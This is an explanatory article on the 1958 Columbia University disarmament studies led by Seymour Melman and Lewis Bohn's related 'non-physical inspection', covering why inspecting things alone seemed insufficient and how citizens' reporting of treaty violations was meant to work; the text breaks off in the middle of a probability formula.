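# Inspection by the people and non-physical inspection in the 1958 Columbia University disarmament studies

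## What were the Columbia disarmament studies, and what were they asked to find out?

Inspection by the people is a proposal for enforcing a disarmament treaty with the help of the people living under it. Citizens of every signatory country would be required to report secret weapons work to an international body, and would be given a safe way to do so and protection afterwards. Seymour Melman proposed it in *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) because a research group he led at Columbia University had concluded that inspectors who looked only at factories, materials and weapons would miss too much. In the same years, Lewis Bohn of the RAND Corporation, a California research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, worked out a related scheme. Inspectors would question people likely to know of a violation. Bohn used the term "non-physical inspection" for methods of detecting violations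 through what people know.

### Why inspection had become the sticking point

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs and were developing missiles to carry them between continents. Their disarmament talks kept stalling on how either government would know that the other was keeping its word. Washington wanted inspection, meaning checks by agreed means, before it gave anything up. Moscow was inclined to see foreign inspectors as spies. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries open their skies to each other's photographic aircraft. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, a 1956 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, presented the American case that only such flights would quickly reveal new airfields, launching platforms or hidden atomic plants, but acknowledged that Moscow had so far rejected the idea.

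The failure of the London disarmament talks in 1957 ended any near prospect of a nuclear test ban, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957). In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests but reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers continued theirs. The US government immediately replied that the move offered no assurance against cheating, according to the Federation's *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958). Test-ban negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The Federation's *Progress Slight at Geneva* (1958) reports that the delegates argued over the agenda for the first three weeks, then went ahead without one.

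### The project at Columbia

Melman's project began in January 1957, nine months before Sputnik. Melman, born in 1917, was a professor of industrial engineering, according to the guide to Columbia University Library's *Seymour Melman papers*. He treated secret rearmament as an industrial engineer would, as a production job needing machines, materials, floor space and above all workers. He assumed that governments urgently wanted a far-reaching disarmament agreement and could reach one if they were satisfied that it was technically possible to watch for cheating. This large assumption set aside most of what diplomats were arguing about and left questions that engineers and scientists could work on: what inspectors should inspect, what legal and administrative powers they would need, whether any system could give a complete guarantee, what it would mean for inspection to work if none could,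 and who would do the inspecting. Melman left out the order in which countries should disarm because it was a political matter.

The resulting book opens with a foreword by William T. R. Fox, the political scientist who directed Columbia's Institute of War and Peace Studies. Melman's General Report follows, and then eighteen papers by specialists on subjects including aerial photography, missile fuels, government budgets and germ warfare. Two of the papers are histories of secret arms production, in Weimar Germany and in Palestine under British rule. William Evan, whose opinion poll appears in the book, blamed limited funds for its small number of questions and for its small samples in four of the six countries polled.

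A companion study, Louis Henkin's *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958), covered the legal questions for Columbia's Legislative Drafting Research Fund. In *Henkin*, a review of the book for the *Michigan Law Review*, Stein (1961) described Melman's project as a parallel technical inquiry by the Institute of War and Peace Studies, and noted that Henkin relied on it in part to imagine what a future treaty would require. Judge Philip Jessup wrote in the book's foreword that nobody seemed to have studied the legal and administrative side of enforcing inspection inside the United States. Henkin found that most such inspection would be constitutional.

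Melman's contributors used only public information, but they could often infer technical details from what a weapon had to do. Eugene Avallone, for example, had no access to the gyroscopes inside long-range missiles, but he could infer from published accounts of the accuracy such missiles needed that some gyroscope parts had to be accurate to within millionths of an inch. Only special machine tools could cut metal that precisely, and few factories had them, so those factories were good places to post an inspector.

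Melman believed the findings were cautious because the researchers had worked without access to secret information, which would probably have revealed more such places. He conceded that it might also have revealed technical ways to bypass the ones already found. He thought the first effect would outweigh the second because a complex weapon needs many distinctive components, so a cheat must escape notice at many points at once, while inspectors need to cover only a few of them reliably.

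The study took the United States as its model area because it had a large population and complex industry, and because Melman thought Americans could best debate a worldwide system if they knew what it would look like at home. He assumed that every other signatory would accept inspection of the same kind and degree. The choice probably made inspection look easier than it would be in the Soviet sphere, where inspectors would start with much less help. Melman himself pointed out that the Soviet sphere had no independent workers' organizations, had trained its people in secrecy for years, and published nothing like the detailed industrial statistics available from the US Census Bureau and the American trade press.

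As a check on the group's own optimism, Melman set up three evasion teams and asked each to plan how to defeat the inspection system. The teams worked separately from the same instructions. Each had a different mix of occupations, and none included soldiers or officials. Their reports covered clandestine production (secretly making forbidden weapons or their parts), preparations made before inspection began, and evasion by a second-rank power.

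Melman envisaged an international inspectorate with staff from many countries and unrestricted access to places and people. His estimates of the field staff needed in the United States alone add up to between 15,000 and 31,000, excluding administrators and inspectors for the laboratories and metalworking plants, which would only be sampled. Ordnance plants accounted for 5,000 to 10,000 of these, while the stations listening for nuclear tests needed only 225. Several people had told Melman that he would never recruit a first-rate staff, so in March 1958 he sent a questionnaire to Columbia's faculties of pure science, engineering and political science. More than half of the recipients replied. Of these, 68 percent said they would consider a two-year appointment, and 16 percent were prepared to serve permanently. The result counts against the claim that nobody qualified would be interested,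 although agreeing to consider a post is not a commitment, and those who liked the idea were presumably more likely to reply.

### Disarmament, evasion and a "workable" system

In the 1958 study, Melman used "disarmament" broadly, for the partial as well as the total elimination of specified weapons, so a treaty that only limited arms would count. But two years later, in a speech covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Melman Attacks Defeatists Who Favor Arms Control* (1960), he sharply distinguished disarmament from arms control, which he called a military plan. The 1958 study considered the most demanding case, a treaty banning the production of all major military equipment. Any inspection method that worked for such a treaty could also serve a more modest one.

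Melman used "evasion" to mean an attempt by people inside or outside a government to violate an agreement it has formally accepted. He thought evasion by a government, or by part of one, was the more serious danger, and he expected fear to motivate it as often as ambition. Officials who distrusted the other side might arm in secret because they thought their country would be unsafe otherwise.

Melman's principal finding was that "workable" systems of inspection were possible, meaning systems that make evasion extremely difficult. He denied that any system could guarantee perfect compliance or needed to, because he judged the gains from relaxing the arms race well worth the risk that somebody might cheat successfully. Official opinion was moving the same way. In 1958, as Time magazine reported, Eisenhower's science advisers found international inspection feasible though not foolproof, so the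 President proposed to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the two countries study the techniques jointly.

"Extremely difficult" is still a loose standard. Melman attached no probability of detection to it, and elsewhere in the General Report he set a higher maximum aim, making evasion "virtually impossible". His definition also combines a technical judgment about how hard a violation would be to carry out, on which an engineer may have special authority, with a judgment about whether the remaining danger is worth accepting. The second judgment depends on how much one fears the other side, so a reader could accept all of Melman's technical conclusions and still consider the danger too great.

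### The test case: 200 to 400 missiles

Melman made the standard more concrete by choosing a specific violation to measure it against. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any one of the world's larger land areas, that is, destroy some or all of its main population centers along with its critical industry. The estimate assumes that about half the missiles would fail or be shot down. An inspection system could therefore miss a few workshops and still do its job, as long as no one assembled a force of that size.

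Melman then estimated how much labor such a force would take. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million in quantity production, excluding research, new factories and the warhead. He put an hour of labor at about $5 including overhead, which makes 400,000 hours per missile. At 2,000 hours per working year, one missile takes 200 man-years, so two hundred missiles take 40,000 man-years and four hundred take 80,000. Each missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts, which workers handled in 6,000 to 10,000 subassemblies.

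All this would have to happen within about two years. Melman doubted that anyone could do it faster, and people frightened enough to try would not want to wait longer. Over two years, his totals mean 20,000 to 40,000 people working at any one time. He pictured the plot starting with a group that included senior officers. The group would be convinced that the politicians who signed the treaty had left the country open to attack, and some officials might privately approve of the plot. He allowed that a government might also do it directly.

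The arithmetic is rough, as Melman said, and it shows the size of the industrial task better than the number of possible witnesses. It converts the whole price of a missile into labor, including the labor used to produce raw materials and electric power. Many of those 40,000 man-years would be the work of miners and power-station workers who did not know where their output was going. Melman also knew that a government might get around the test by hiding finished missiles before the inspectors arrived, or by making biological weapons, which would need far less industrial effort.

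### Melman, Evan and Bohn

Even with those reservations, the figures led Melman towards the idea behind inspection by the people, which was that if a secret project needs thousands of workers, any of them might reveal it. He presented the proposal as his own in the General Report, and Evan credited it to him. Evan, an assistant professor of sociology at Columbia who specialized in industry and the law, studied whether the public would accept a duty to reveal such secrets. In March 1958 he had polling organizations ask people this in the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, India and Japan.

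Bohn worked at RAND, contributed no paper to the Columbia volume, and came to his idea independently. The source for his independence is Portnoy's 1971 note in the *Cornell International Law Journal*, *Arms Control Procedure*, which describes the two men as "working independently" in the late 1950s (and wrongly gives Bohn's first name as Louis). Portnoy treated their proposals as essentially one idea. Both rely on what people know, but Melman's inspectorate would mostly wait for citizens to come forward, whereas Bohn's inspectors would pick the people to ask. "The Columbia studies" and "non-physical inspection" therefore refer to different things.

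Melman published first, in 1958. Bohn's approach appeared in 1960 in RAND's *Psychological inspection*, a 36-page paper on seeking violations "in people, not in places", which recommended the method as a supplement to physical inspection. In 1961 Bohn published a chapter, "Non-Physical Inspection Techniques", in a collection edited by D. G. Brennan. Brennan had written the paper on detecting missile tests for Melman's book, so the two groups were clearly connected by then.

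Some evidence suggests that Bohn had the idea earlier. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, in an article adapted from his chapter in a 1992 book on abolishing nuclear weapons, cited a RAND memorandum by Bohn dated 1956. If the date is right, Bohn had written something before the Columbia project existed. But the citation places the memorandum in *Inspection for Disarmament*, and that book's table of contents lists nothing by Bohn. Rotblat may have known the memorandum from a mention in the book and cited it as if it were printed there. In that case, Melman had heard of Bohn's work by 1958. He could still have reached his own proposal independently, but the only evidence that he did would be Portnoy's statement, made thirteen years later with a footnote that cites only Melman's pages and Bohn's 1961 chapter.

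## Why did the authors think that inspecting things was not enough?

Melman asked most of his specialists, in effect, whether making one part of a weapon required anything so unusual that an inspector could catch a cheat by watching for it. Some found such a step, but others reported that almost any well-equipped factory could make their part of a missile. Nobody had a reliable way to tell whether a government had hidden weapons before the inspectors arrived. Melman also commissioned two histories of people who had made arms in secret while inspectors were looking for the weapons. He concluded that an inspectorate would need information from the people doing the work.

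### What inspectors could catch

Weapons tests were the easiest activity to detect. A nuclear explosion produces sound waves, earth tremors, a flash of light and radioactive debris, so anyone testing in secret has several signals to hide. Jay Orear, who wrote the paper on bomb tests, concluded that stations within 300 miles of a blast would detect any bomb appreciably larger than the "blockbusters" that aircraft dropped in the Second World War. He also thought that seismographs could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, even if the testers timed the explosion to coincide with one.

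His claim about earthquakes soon looked too confident. In July and August 1958, experts from the West and the Soviet bloc met in Geneva to discuss how to police a test ban. Scoville describes the meeting in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the scientists' estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would produce the same seismic signals as a deep underground explosion of about five kilotons. Even here, where physical inspection was strongest, instruments could not settle every case, so a team would have to inspect the suspicious ones on site. Each time, it might have to search 40 to 80 square miles because the instruments could not locate the source more precisely.

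D. G. Brennan proposed using radar to detect missile tests. He argued that a modest worldwide network would make secret launches of long-range rockets virtually impossible. It needed fewer stations than Orear's, so the two could share sites. Melman recommended both kinds of monitoring as a way to begin disarmament, partly because neither required inspecting factories, which was politically awkward.

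But a government that already had a proven missile could build more without testing it. Inspectors would then have to find the production, and their chances of doing so would vary greatly from one part of the missile to another.

High-precision gyroscopes were the best case for physical inspection. Besides the rare machine tools that Avallone had identified, their makers needed mounts to isolate the machines from vibration, dust-free rooms, purpose-built testing equipment and specially trained workers. Many plants made gyroscopes for the automatic pilots of commercial aircraft, but few could reach the accuracy that a long-range missile required. Melman warned that this advantage might not last, because high-precision gyroscopes would become ordinary products if airliners came to need equally precise guidance.

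Inspectors could also watch the production of nuclear explosives. James Boyd, a chemical engineer, estimated that a plant for separating uranium 235 would cost about $1 billion. He considered theft from power reactors a greater danger, especially after a reprocessing plant had removed the radioactive waste from used fuel and left plutonium that someone could carry off. Inspectors could guard the separated plutonium closely, but their records would be inexact because plants processing uranium for explosives could measure what went in and what came out only to within a few percent.

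### Where they would miss too much

John Walsh reported that someone could build the electronic parts of a missile's guidance system from components sold in well-equipped radio shops. Computers for missiles were also becoming harder to distinguish from computers for offices and laboratories, because both used transistors and standardized subassemblies. Melman acknowledged that secret information might reveal some distinctive component, but he cautiously assumed there was none.

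Inspectors would also have trouble detecting a secret missile program from its fuel. Charles Marsel pointed out that rockets could burn combinations such as liquid oxygen and gasoline, or solid fuels made from common chemicals like glycerine and nitrocellulose. Industry used so much of these that inspectors would be unlikely to notice the amount a secret program took. Only a few "exotic" high-energy fuels, such as the boranes, had no other use. Henry Burlage found some unusual pumps and valves in liquid-fueled rocket engines, but he thought solid-fuel engines were simple enough for many firms to make. Bruno Boley thought the heat-resistant alloys and structural designs of missile bodies could provide useful clues, but he found no single item that would reveal a secret program.

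Aerial photography had the opposite weakness, since it could find factories but not finished missiles. Walter Levison reported that photographs could show details as small as a foot across and would readily reveal large plants or massed troops. But finding an underground launching site was like picking out manhole covers from 50,000 feet. He expected aerial inspection to be almost useless once intercontinental missiles were in service. His finding undercut the American case for Open Skies. In 1956 Air & Space Forces Magazine had argued that the two sides could monitor each other's weapons if they located all of them at the outset and were assured that nobody was secretly building significant numbers of new ones. Melman's specialists found both conditions hard to meet.

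Auditors could not be sure of finding the money either. Jesse Burkhead estimated that officials could readily conceal the purpose of up to $100 million in the US federal budget by moving funds between accounts or spreading them under unrelated titles. They could also hide larger sums, but with increasing difficulty. Melman thought that a government could hide the cost of his 200 to 400 missiles, which was $400 million to $800 million over two years. Even the lower figure comes to $200 million a year, twice what Burkhead considered easy to hide. A League of Nations commission had been more hopeful in 1933, when it recommended a standard form of military accounts as a workable control after testing it on the budgets of several countries.

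Biological weapons could make much of this effort irrelevant. Vincent Groupé explained that a laboratory developing them would have the same equipment and staff as one doing medical research. Taking samples might even mislead inspectors, because many dangerous strains grow only in a culture medium developed for them. An inspector who did not know that medium would find nothing and clear the laboratory. Large-scale production and field trials would be easier to spot, since they needed special incinerators and heavily guarded open land. Melman still thought a small country might manage to develop such a weapon.

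Melman generally answered these weaknesses by combining methods. An odd item in a budget proves little, but an inspector can follow it to a factory, where an unusual alloy or a suspicious accident may be stronger evidence. Herbert Solomon's paper showed how inspectors could visit a random sample of plants when there were too many to watch. Melman thought the risk of such a visit would be a major deterrent. But combining methods works best against a project still under way, which has to keep buying materials and running machines, and much less well against weapons already finished and stored.

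### The problem of hidden stocks

Suppose a treaty comes into force and each government declares how many warheads and missiles it holds. The inspectors can count the declared weapons, but they also need to know whether there are others.

Military records would help inspectors a little. Armies give expensive equipment serial numbers and record each transfer, so a forger would have to keep many documents consistent. Chemists can also test the age of paper and ink. But Melman thought a government could keep a second, false set of books on a large scale, and he did not consider records a firm basis for checking a declaration.

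Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein tried a way round the paperwork. A factory that makes more goods generally uses more electricity, water and other inputs. If inspectors watched a plant for a while, they could work out an equation of the form

output = a + b₁ × (electricity used) + b₂ × (water used) + …

and then insert figures from old utility records to estimate what the plant had produced in earlier years. If the estimate came out well above the declared production, the government would have some explaining to do. Derman and Klein tested the idea with the help of a midwestern manufacturer of a precision motor-driven product. They found that the error could well be larger than anyone checking a declaration of stockpiled weapons could tolerate.

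One problem was that the plant kept changing. Its workers had become steadily more productive through many small improvements, so the relation between inputs and output in the observed months did not hold for earlier years. Melman expected the same of virtually any large factory. Derman and Klein also saw that if a plant regularly withdrew a fixed proportion of its finished goods without recording them, the statistics would be unlikely to reveal the loss.

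A small percentage error in estimating past weapons production can be very dangerous. If a country had made 10,000 warheads, a 3 percent uncertainty would amount to 300 of them, enough to arm the force that Melman wanted inspectors to prevent. He called the problem of verifying past production "substantially unsolved" and expected that early treaties might control new production but let governments keep registered caches of arms. The problem lasted well beyond 1958. A later US National Academies study of ways to find clandestine nuclear stocks attempted only a very rough estimate of how much might go undetected.

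### The underground arsenal in Palestine

The technical papers dealt with what inspectors might miss. Melman sought evidence of what inspectors had actually missed from Gershon Rivlin, a lieutenant colonel who wrote mainly about the Haganah, the Jewish underground army in Palestine under British rule. Melman also went to see for himself and heard extensive testimony from people who had run the Haganah's secret workshops.

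The British had great advantages as inspectors. The country was small, and they governed it with an army, a police force and a civil service on the spot. They searched vehicles on the roads, checked airports and seaports, and went from house to house under curfew. Even so, the Haganah ran a network of workshops, some with a handful of workers and others with more than a hundred. It had its own storage, transport, finance and modest weapons research, which it directed from premises that looked like ordinary business offices. The workshops made small arms, grenades, and mortars of up to three inches with their shells, and the Haganah eventually moved arms around the country by the truckload. By Melman's account, the British found no more than one percent of the weapons the underground made or imported.

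According to The Jewish Press (2023), the Haganah could secretly build the Sten submachine gun but not the 9-millimeter cartridges it fired. It bought bullet-making machines in Poland in 1938, could not bring them in on the eve of war, and meanwhile chose a hill at Rehovot as the place to disguise a factory. Melman hoped inspectors could exploit the need for special machinery as a bottleneck in missile production, but the bullet factory suggests that a determined organization may get past such a bottleneck.

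Disguise worked partly because the Haganah had studied the people it was hiding from. Melman described a workshop, at an unspecified location, inside a tannery whose smell kept inspecting officers out. He concluded that an inspectorate should recruit from many countries, since what looks or smells normal to an officer from one country may seem odd to an officer from another. But he attributed the underground's success mainly to the people around it. The underground's leaders told him they knew of no proven case of a British agent inside the organization.

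The one percent figure is uncertain, because only the underground could have known how many weapons it had, and Melman did not explain how anyone had worked out the proportion. The British did make large finds. In *Arms cache discovered in Tel Aviv believed to contain 750000 in weapons*, JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that police had uncovered one of the Haganah's largest dumps in an engineering plant. If that dump held no more than one percent of the total, the whole arsenal would have been at least a hundred times as large. An arsenal that size is possible after about twenty years of smuggling and manufacture, but it makes the one percent figure look more like a veteran's estimate than a measurement.

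Melman himself noted a further difference in a footnote. The British already suspected that the secret arms network existed and were trying to find it, whereas a disarmament inspectorate would mainly have to establish whether anyone had broken the treaty. Finding a single large dump might be enough to establish that. A search that missed most of the Haganah's weapons could still have proved a violation.

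### Secret rearmament in Weimar Germany

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and prohibited tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The victors sent an Inter-Allied Control Commission to enforce these terms. E. J. Gumbel, who wrote the German history for Melman's book, thought the government was mainly responsible for the evasion that followed. In his opening paragraphs, reprinted in RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018), he calls the case a classic example of a state using its powers to evade disarmament. He added that substantial popular backing, a group of soldiers and nationalists dedicated to evasion, and adequate technical methods had made it possible.

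Some of the methods were simple, such as making arms in factories alongside ordinary products, operating other workshops underground, and leaving hollow spaces in walls for weapon parts. The most ingenious was the "floating inventory", a consignment of weapons that its owners kept moving by rail freight from one shipping point to the next, so that no warehouse held it for long.

Much of the work took place outside Germany. The website article *World War I Versailles Peace Treaty* describes submarines built to German designs in Finland and Spain, a Junkers aircraft factory in Russia, and Krupp's control of the Swedish arms maker Bofors. The article relies heavily on Gumbel's paper and is careless in places. The Commission could not investigate in Russia. A treaty of the kind Melman imagined would have blocked much of this work abroad, because every signatory would have had to admit inspectors.

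The inspectors in Germany were also weaker than the British in Palestine. There were only a few hundred of them, and some narrowly escaped revolver shots, according to General Morgan, quoted in the Patea & Waverley Press' *Disarming Germany* (1925). Inspection stopped when France occupied the Ruhr in 1923. Germany agreed the next year to let it resume, but Time reported that Chancellor Marx wanted a month's delay and asked that the general inventory of armaments come as late as possible.

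Yet the Commission detected a good deal. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported that in June 1925 the Commission publicly accused Germany of obstruction and of secretly keeping surplus weapons. According to *Germany's Obligations*, a 1933 newspaper story, a later report described hidden arms, new fortifications and military training for the young, and the Allies kept that report secret from 1927 on. Better inspectors could not have solved the problem, which was at least as much a lack of political will as a failure of inspection, because the Allies knew that Germany was violating the treaty and did not stop it.

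Some of the most striking disclosures came from people outside the Commission. *World War I Versailles Peace Treaty* reports that in 1926 dockers at Stettin grew suspicious of three Soviet ships and insisted on seeing the cargo, which turned out to be about 350,000 illegal grenades for the German army. Reporters and antiwar politicians published evidence of other violations. The Commission itself offered cash for information about arms caches, although it could not properly protect even its own staff. News of the violations leaked repeatedly in Weimar Germany, a divided country with a fairly free press.

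### What the two cases had in common

Melman concluded from the two histories that successful clandestine production requires three conditions. A core of people must believe in a cause strongly enough to take serious personal risks for it. A substantial part of the population, including a government or something like one, must support them and shield them from the inspectors. The core group must also learn to make its work look ordinary to the inspectors.

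The argument depends mostly on the middle condition. Gumbel held that extensive illegal arms production needs the complicity of at least part of a government, and Melman thought both cases supported him. The Jews of Palestine had no state, but they gave their allegiance to a "shadow government" that operated through the Jewish Agency and included the directors of the secret army. Later research on Germany supports Gumbel on this point. In *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service*, Bergien (2008) describes wide national and local support for the illegal preparations and asks why civil servants collaborated with the army.

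A government can also rely on ordinary workplace habits to keep a secret. Factory workers often make parts without knowing what the finished machine will be, and managers sometimes keep it from them deliberately. The Manhattan Project had built the atomic bomb this way. Melman therefore wanted every government to give the inspectorate a list of all the places where it permitted confidential work, for whatever reason. He also recognized that a government that ruled by terror might not need popular support, since it might force resentful people to keep its secret.

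Melman concluded that, under these conditions, a government could evade much of any inspection system that covered only products, materials and machines and did not seek information from the workers. He made an exception for bomb and missile tests.

Two successes, Palestine and Germany, are a thin basis for general conditions. Melman examined no secret arms program that inspectors had stopped, so he could not show that failed programs lacked what these two had in common. The Haganah made small arms and mortars, but Melman's own study left out small arms because they no longer decided wars between large countries. The US Army's Redstone missile was 63 feet long and traveled by road in two sections, and a new missile plant near San Diego had cost $40 million. Hiding a mortar workshop in a town full of sympathizers is little evidence that anyone could hide a plant like that. Germany's aircraft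 and submarines are a closer comparison, but the Germans developed much of that technology abroad.

The histories show that neighbors, officials and fellow workers can make a search much harder when they side with those hiding the weapons. They are weaker evidence about machines, so the claim that inspectors would struggle to find missiles has to rest on the technical papers, mainly on their evidence about electronics, solid-fuel engines and hidden stocks.

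### The evasion teams

Melman's three evasion teams, which approached the problem as cheats would, all thought that producing intricate weapons in secret would be very difficult, even with ingenious methods. This confirmed Melman's earlier estimate. Team B, which studied preparations made before inspection began, thought that hiding arms while disarmament was still being introduced was the plan most likely to succeed, and Melman agreed.

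Team B's proposals included missiles in fixed positions under water, and it described deadly weapons that as few as six men could operate. Melman warned that the reports might dismay readers, but he did not think he was giving away secrets. The *New York Times* had already reported in April 1958 that the Navy had fired missiles from under water. He also assumed that full-time military planners had devised worse than his amateurs could in a short time.

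Melman argued from the teams' plans that successful evasion requires an "evasion mentality" among the people running it, which no engineer could inspect. They must hold an ideology that makes evading disarmament necessary and regard making and using weapons of mass destruction as reasonable or even praiseworthy. As long as enough of a population thinks this way, there will probably be some technical way to cheat. Someone suggested to Melman that an international agency might monitor political debate for signs of such a mentality. He passed the idea on in a footnote without discussing what it would do to free speech.

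He hoped that disarmament would weaken the evasion mentality by reducing fear. Even a partial agreement, if inspectors could verify it, would ease tension and so make the next agreement safer. In the end he expected the best protection to come from a society in which most people found such weapons unthinkable. He argued that six men might fire a missile but could not carry on a military campaign without help from at least part of the population. However, this would offer little protection if six men whom inspectors had missed could destroy several cities before they needed anyone else's help.

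### From a workforce to witnesses

A missile program needs a large workforce, which makes it hard to hide and gives inspectors many potential informants. Melman's 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of work would involve almost the whole range of skilled industrial, technical and scientific occupations, as well as people to pack the parts, truck them and unload them. Melman argued that a single defector would reveal that the project existed and something about what it was.

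His argument depends on how many of those people understand what they are doing. If 20,000 people work on the project and each independently has one chance in a thousand of reporting it, at least one report is almost certain. But if managers divide up the work so that only 200 people know its purpose, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18 percent. It rises to about 87 percent if each of the 200 has one chance in a hundred of reporting the project. The chance of a report therefore depends far more on how many people know enough to recognize a violation, and how willing they are to report it, than on the total number of man-years.

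People also do not decide independently whether to report. The Haganah's workers shared a cause, and their neighbors would have regarded an informer as a traitor. A larger workforce may then bring few extra reports, because the same loyalty restrains everyone. So Palestine is awkward evidence for Melman, because it shows both why inspectors need help from insiders and why they may not get it. The Stettin dockers are a better precedent. Not everyone in their port shared the army's aims, and they needed no technical training to see that something was wrong with the cargo.

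Team B's plan presents a different difficulty, since hiding finished missiles takes far fewer people than building them. Melman maintained that secret stores would still require many people, which is hard to reconcile with weapons that six men could operate. He was more convincing when he suggested that the people who produce arms could help inspectors find hidden stocks as well as current production. Workers who had built missiles legally before the treaty might remember how many had left the plant, even if only a few soldiers knew where the missing ones had gone.

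## How was inspection by the people supposed to work?

Melman set out the scheme in a few pages of the General Report, as a list of provisions rather than a draft treaty. He wanted the public to form a "randomly distributed network of inspection" alongside the official one. Even plotters who found out which factories had inspectors could not easily tell which of their own machinists or truck drivers would inform on them.

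Portnoy later listed four requirements for such a network: enough people willing to report, a safe way for them to do so, the ability to recognize a violation, and an authority able to check their reports. Melman had a provision for each, though he developed some much further than others.

### The duty and the message

The treaty would require people to report violations. A worker who told a foreign body about a secret weapons plant might otherwise be committing treason, but under this clause, as Rotblat argued in *Societal Verification* (1993), the worker would be obeying the law. Evan noted that this was unusual because individual citizens, as well as governments, would have duties to a body above the nation. Melman named no penalty for people who knew of a violation and kept quiet, so the clause would mainly have given people permission to report.

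People would also have to hear about the duty from someone other than their government, which might be breaking the treaty. Melman therefore wanted the signatories to guarantee the inspectorate a minimum amount of radio and television time and newspaper space. Inspectors could also take part in the work of local universities. Their central message would be that the treaty protected mankind from mutual extermination, and that breaking it was therefore a crime against humanity. Melman hoped that people who accepted this would feel bound by the treaty themselves, and that officials caught violating it would be unable to keep their positions.

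He did not say how much airtime would be enough. An hour of broadcasts a week from the inspectorate might have little effect if the national press presented informants as traitors.

### What people would look for

The inspectorate would publish descriptions of the signs of secret weapons work. Melman's examples included certain industrial processes and machines, parts with unusually exact dimensions, and materials that could withstand unusual stress or heat. He also wanted people to watch for school and university workshops making military components, disguised research laboratories, and certain kinds of accident.

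Doctors could help too. L. S. Penrose, who wrote the book's paper on radiation and public health, pointed out that a heavy dose of radiation soon produces drastic symptoms, which hospitals could watch for. Other possible signs of a hidden nuclear plant were workers wearing film badges to record their exposure, carrying pocket radiation meters and having blood tests about every three months. Melman recognized that these clues were limited, because ordinary medical and physics laboratories take many of the same precautions and a disciplined secret organization could treat its casualties out of public view.

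A published list of signs could help people realize that something odd they had noticed mattered. But only a specialist would understand many of the signs, and even a specialist might need to know more. A machinist can tell that a gear is accurate to millionths of an inch without knowing who will buy it or what it will go into. Portnoy suggested advertising in technical journals, which would at least reach the readers most likely to understand the signs.

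Publishing the list would also tell evaders what to disguise, and the list would go out of date as weapons changed. Melman saw a strong case for letting the international authority redefine what was forbidden. Otherwise a government might insist that inspectors look only for signs of an obsolete technology.

### The postal test

Melman gave the most detail on how reports would reach the inspectorate. The inspectorate would announce an address in the capital city, and people would write to it. To detect interference with the mail, the inspectorate would constantly post its own letters and packages to that address from various parts of the country. If one failed to arrive or showed signs of tampering, the inspectors would know that someone was working against them. Melman wanted the designers of the trial envelopes to use the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives, presumably so that nobody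 could open and reseal one without leaving a trace.

The test works as long as censors cannot tell an informant's letter from a trial letter. Suppose they remove one letter in a hundred at random. If the inspectorate posts 300 trial letters, the chance that at least one disappears is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Some letters get lost even without censorship, so the inspectorate would first have to learn the normal rate of loss.

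However, censors need not choose letters at random. They might follow the inspectors who posted the trial letters, let those letters through and stop the rest. The police could also leave the mail alone and watch the mailboxes, and trial letters would not show whether this made people afraid to write.

Portnoy still thought the post would be enough, and he preferred it to more ambitious suggestions because it intruded less on national sovereignty. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, had asked scientists to design a free radio set for every household, tuned to the international authority's wavelength.

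### From a report to an inspection

Anyone who reported clandestine production would automatically come under the inspectorate's protection, which might include help in moving to another country. Inspectors would then investigate the report. Under Melman's proposal, they would have unrestricted access to places and people. If someone reported a suspicious accident, for example, the inspectors would demand to see the premises and the people involved. Melman considered the ability to follow up suspicious evidence essential to every method of inspection.

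He wanted unrestricted access because nobody could list in advance the places that might matter. New technologies would create new ways of making weapons, which determined people would find new ways to hide. Inspectors also needed to be free to combine different kinds of evidence. They could, for instance, sample professional registers and the alumni lists of technical schools to find out what people with critical skills were doing. A letter about a strange laboratory would be stronger evidence if several bacteriologists had recently moved to the same town and nobody could say where they worked.

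Melman left much of the procedure to the lawyers. He noted that a treaty might need enforceable standards for dealing with uncooperative officials, but he did not propose any, and he set no time limit for admitting inspectors. If inspectors were delayed, a government that had learned of a report might move the weapons, much as secret German stocks were moved around by rail in the 1920s.

### What Melman hoped to gain

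Melman expected information from the public to fill the gaps in physical inspection. Someone assembling a missile's electronics, for example, might know what the ordinary-looking components were for. Portnoy explained the gap by dividing the development of a weapon into research, testing, production and deployment. Instruments and satellites are good at detecting tests and deployed weapons, but research and production can go on inside far more buildings than anyone could inspect. Research needs highly skilled staff and production needs many workers, so there are many potential informants at both of these stages. A report at either stage would also come early, giving other governments more time to respond.

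The scheme might also discourage people from attempting evasion, though Melman claimed only that the possibility of disclosure would deter it "in some measure". Even if nobody betrayed them, the risk would force plotters to vet their workers, split up tasks and stop people from comparing notes. These precautions would slow a project that Melman thought had to finish in about two years.

Melman's largest hope was that people would come to feel a loyalty to peace that crossed national borders. Secret arming in Germany and Palestine had depended on people who thought it patriotic. He believed that such a loyalty would take some of the force out of nationalist appeals, so plotters would find fewer helpers and face more informants. Portnoy thought this might be the most significant effect of all, because a public campaign for the treaty would also confuse and demoralize the officials whose help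 an evading government needed. This loyalty would be hardest to achieve when a country felt threatened, which is also when Melman thought secret arming was likely to begin.

Melman recommended inspection by the people, "to the extent that it is workable", as support for technical inspection. He warned that none of his methods was sufficient by itself. Inspectors would still have to check the allegations in an informant's letter.

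### Would one defector be enough?

Melman applied his claim about a single defector to hidden weapons as well as to production. He wrote in a 1958 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, quoted in Bansak (2012), that one leak from anyone involved in preparing a secret stockpile "would be sufficient to frustrate its use".

He did not calculate how likely that one leak was. A simple model, which is not Melman's, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that n people know of a violation and that each, independently of the others, has a probability p of reporting it before the project is complete. The chance that a given person stays silent is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore

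1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

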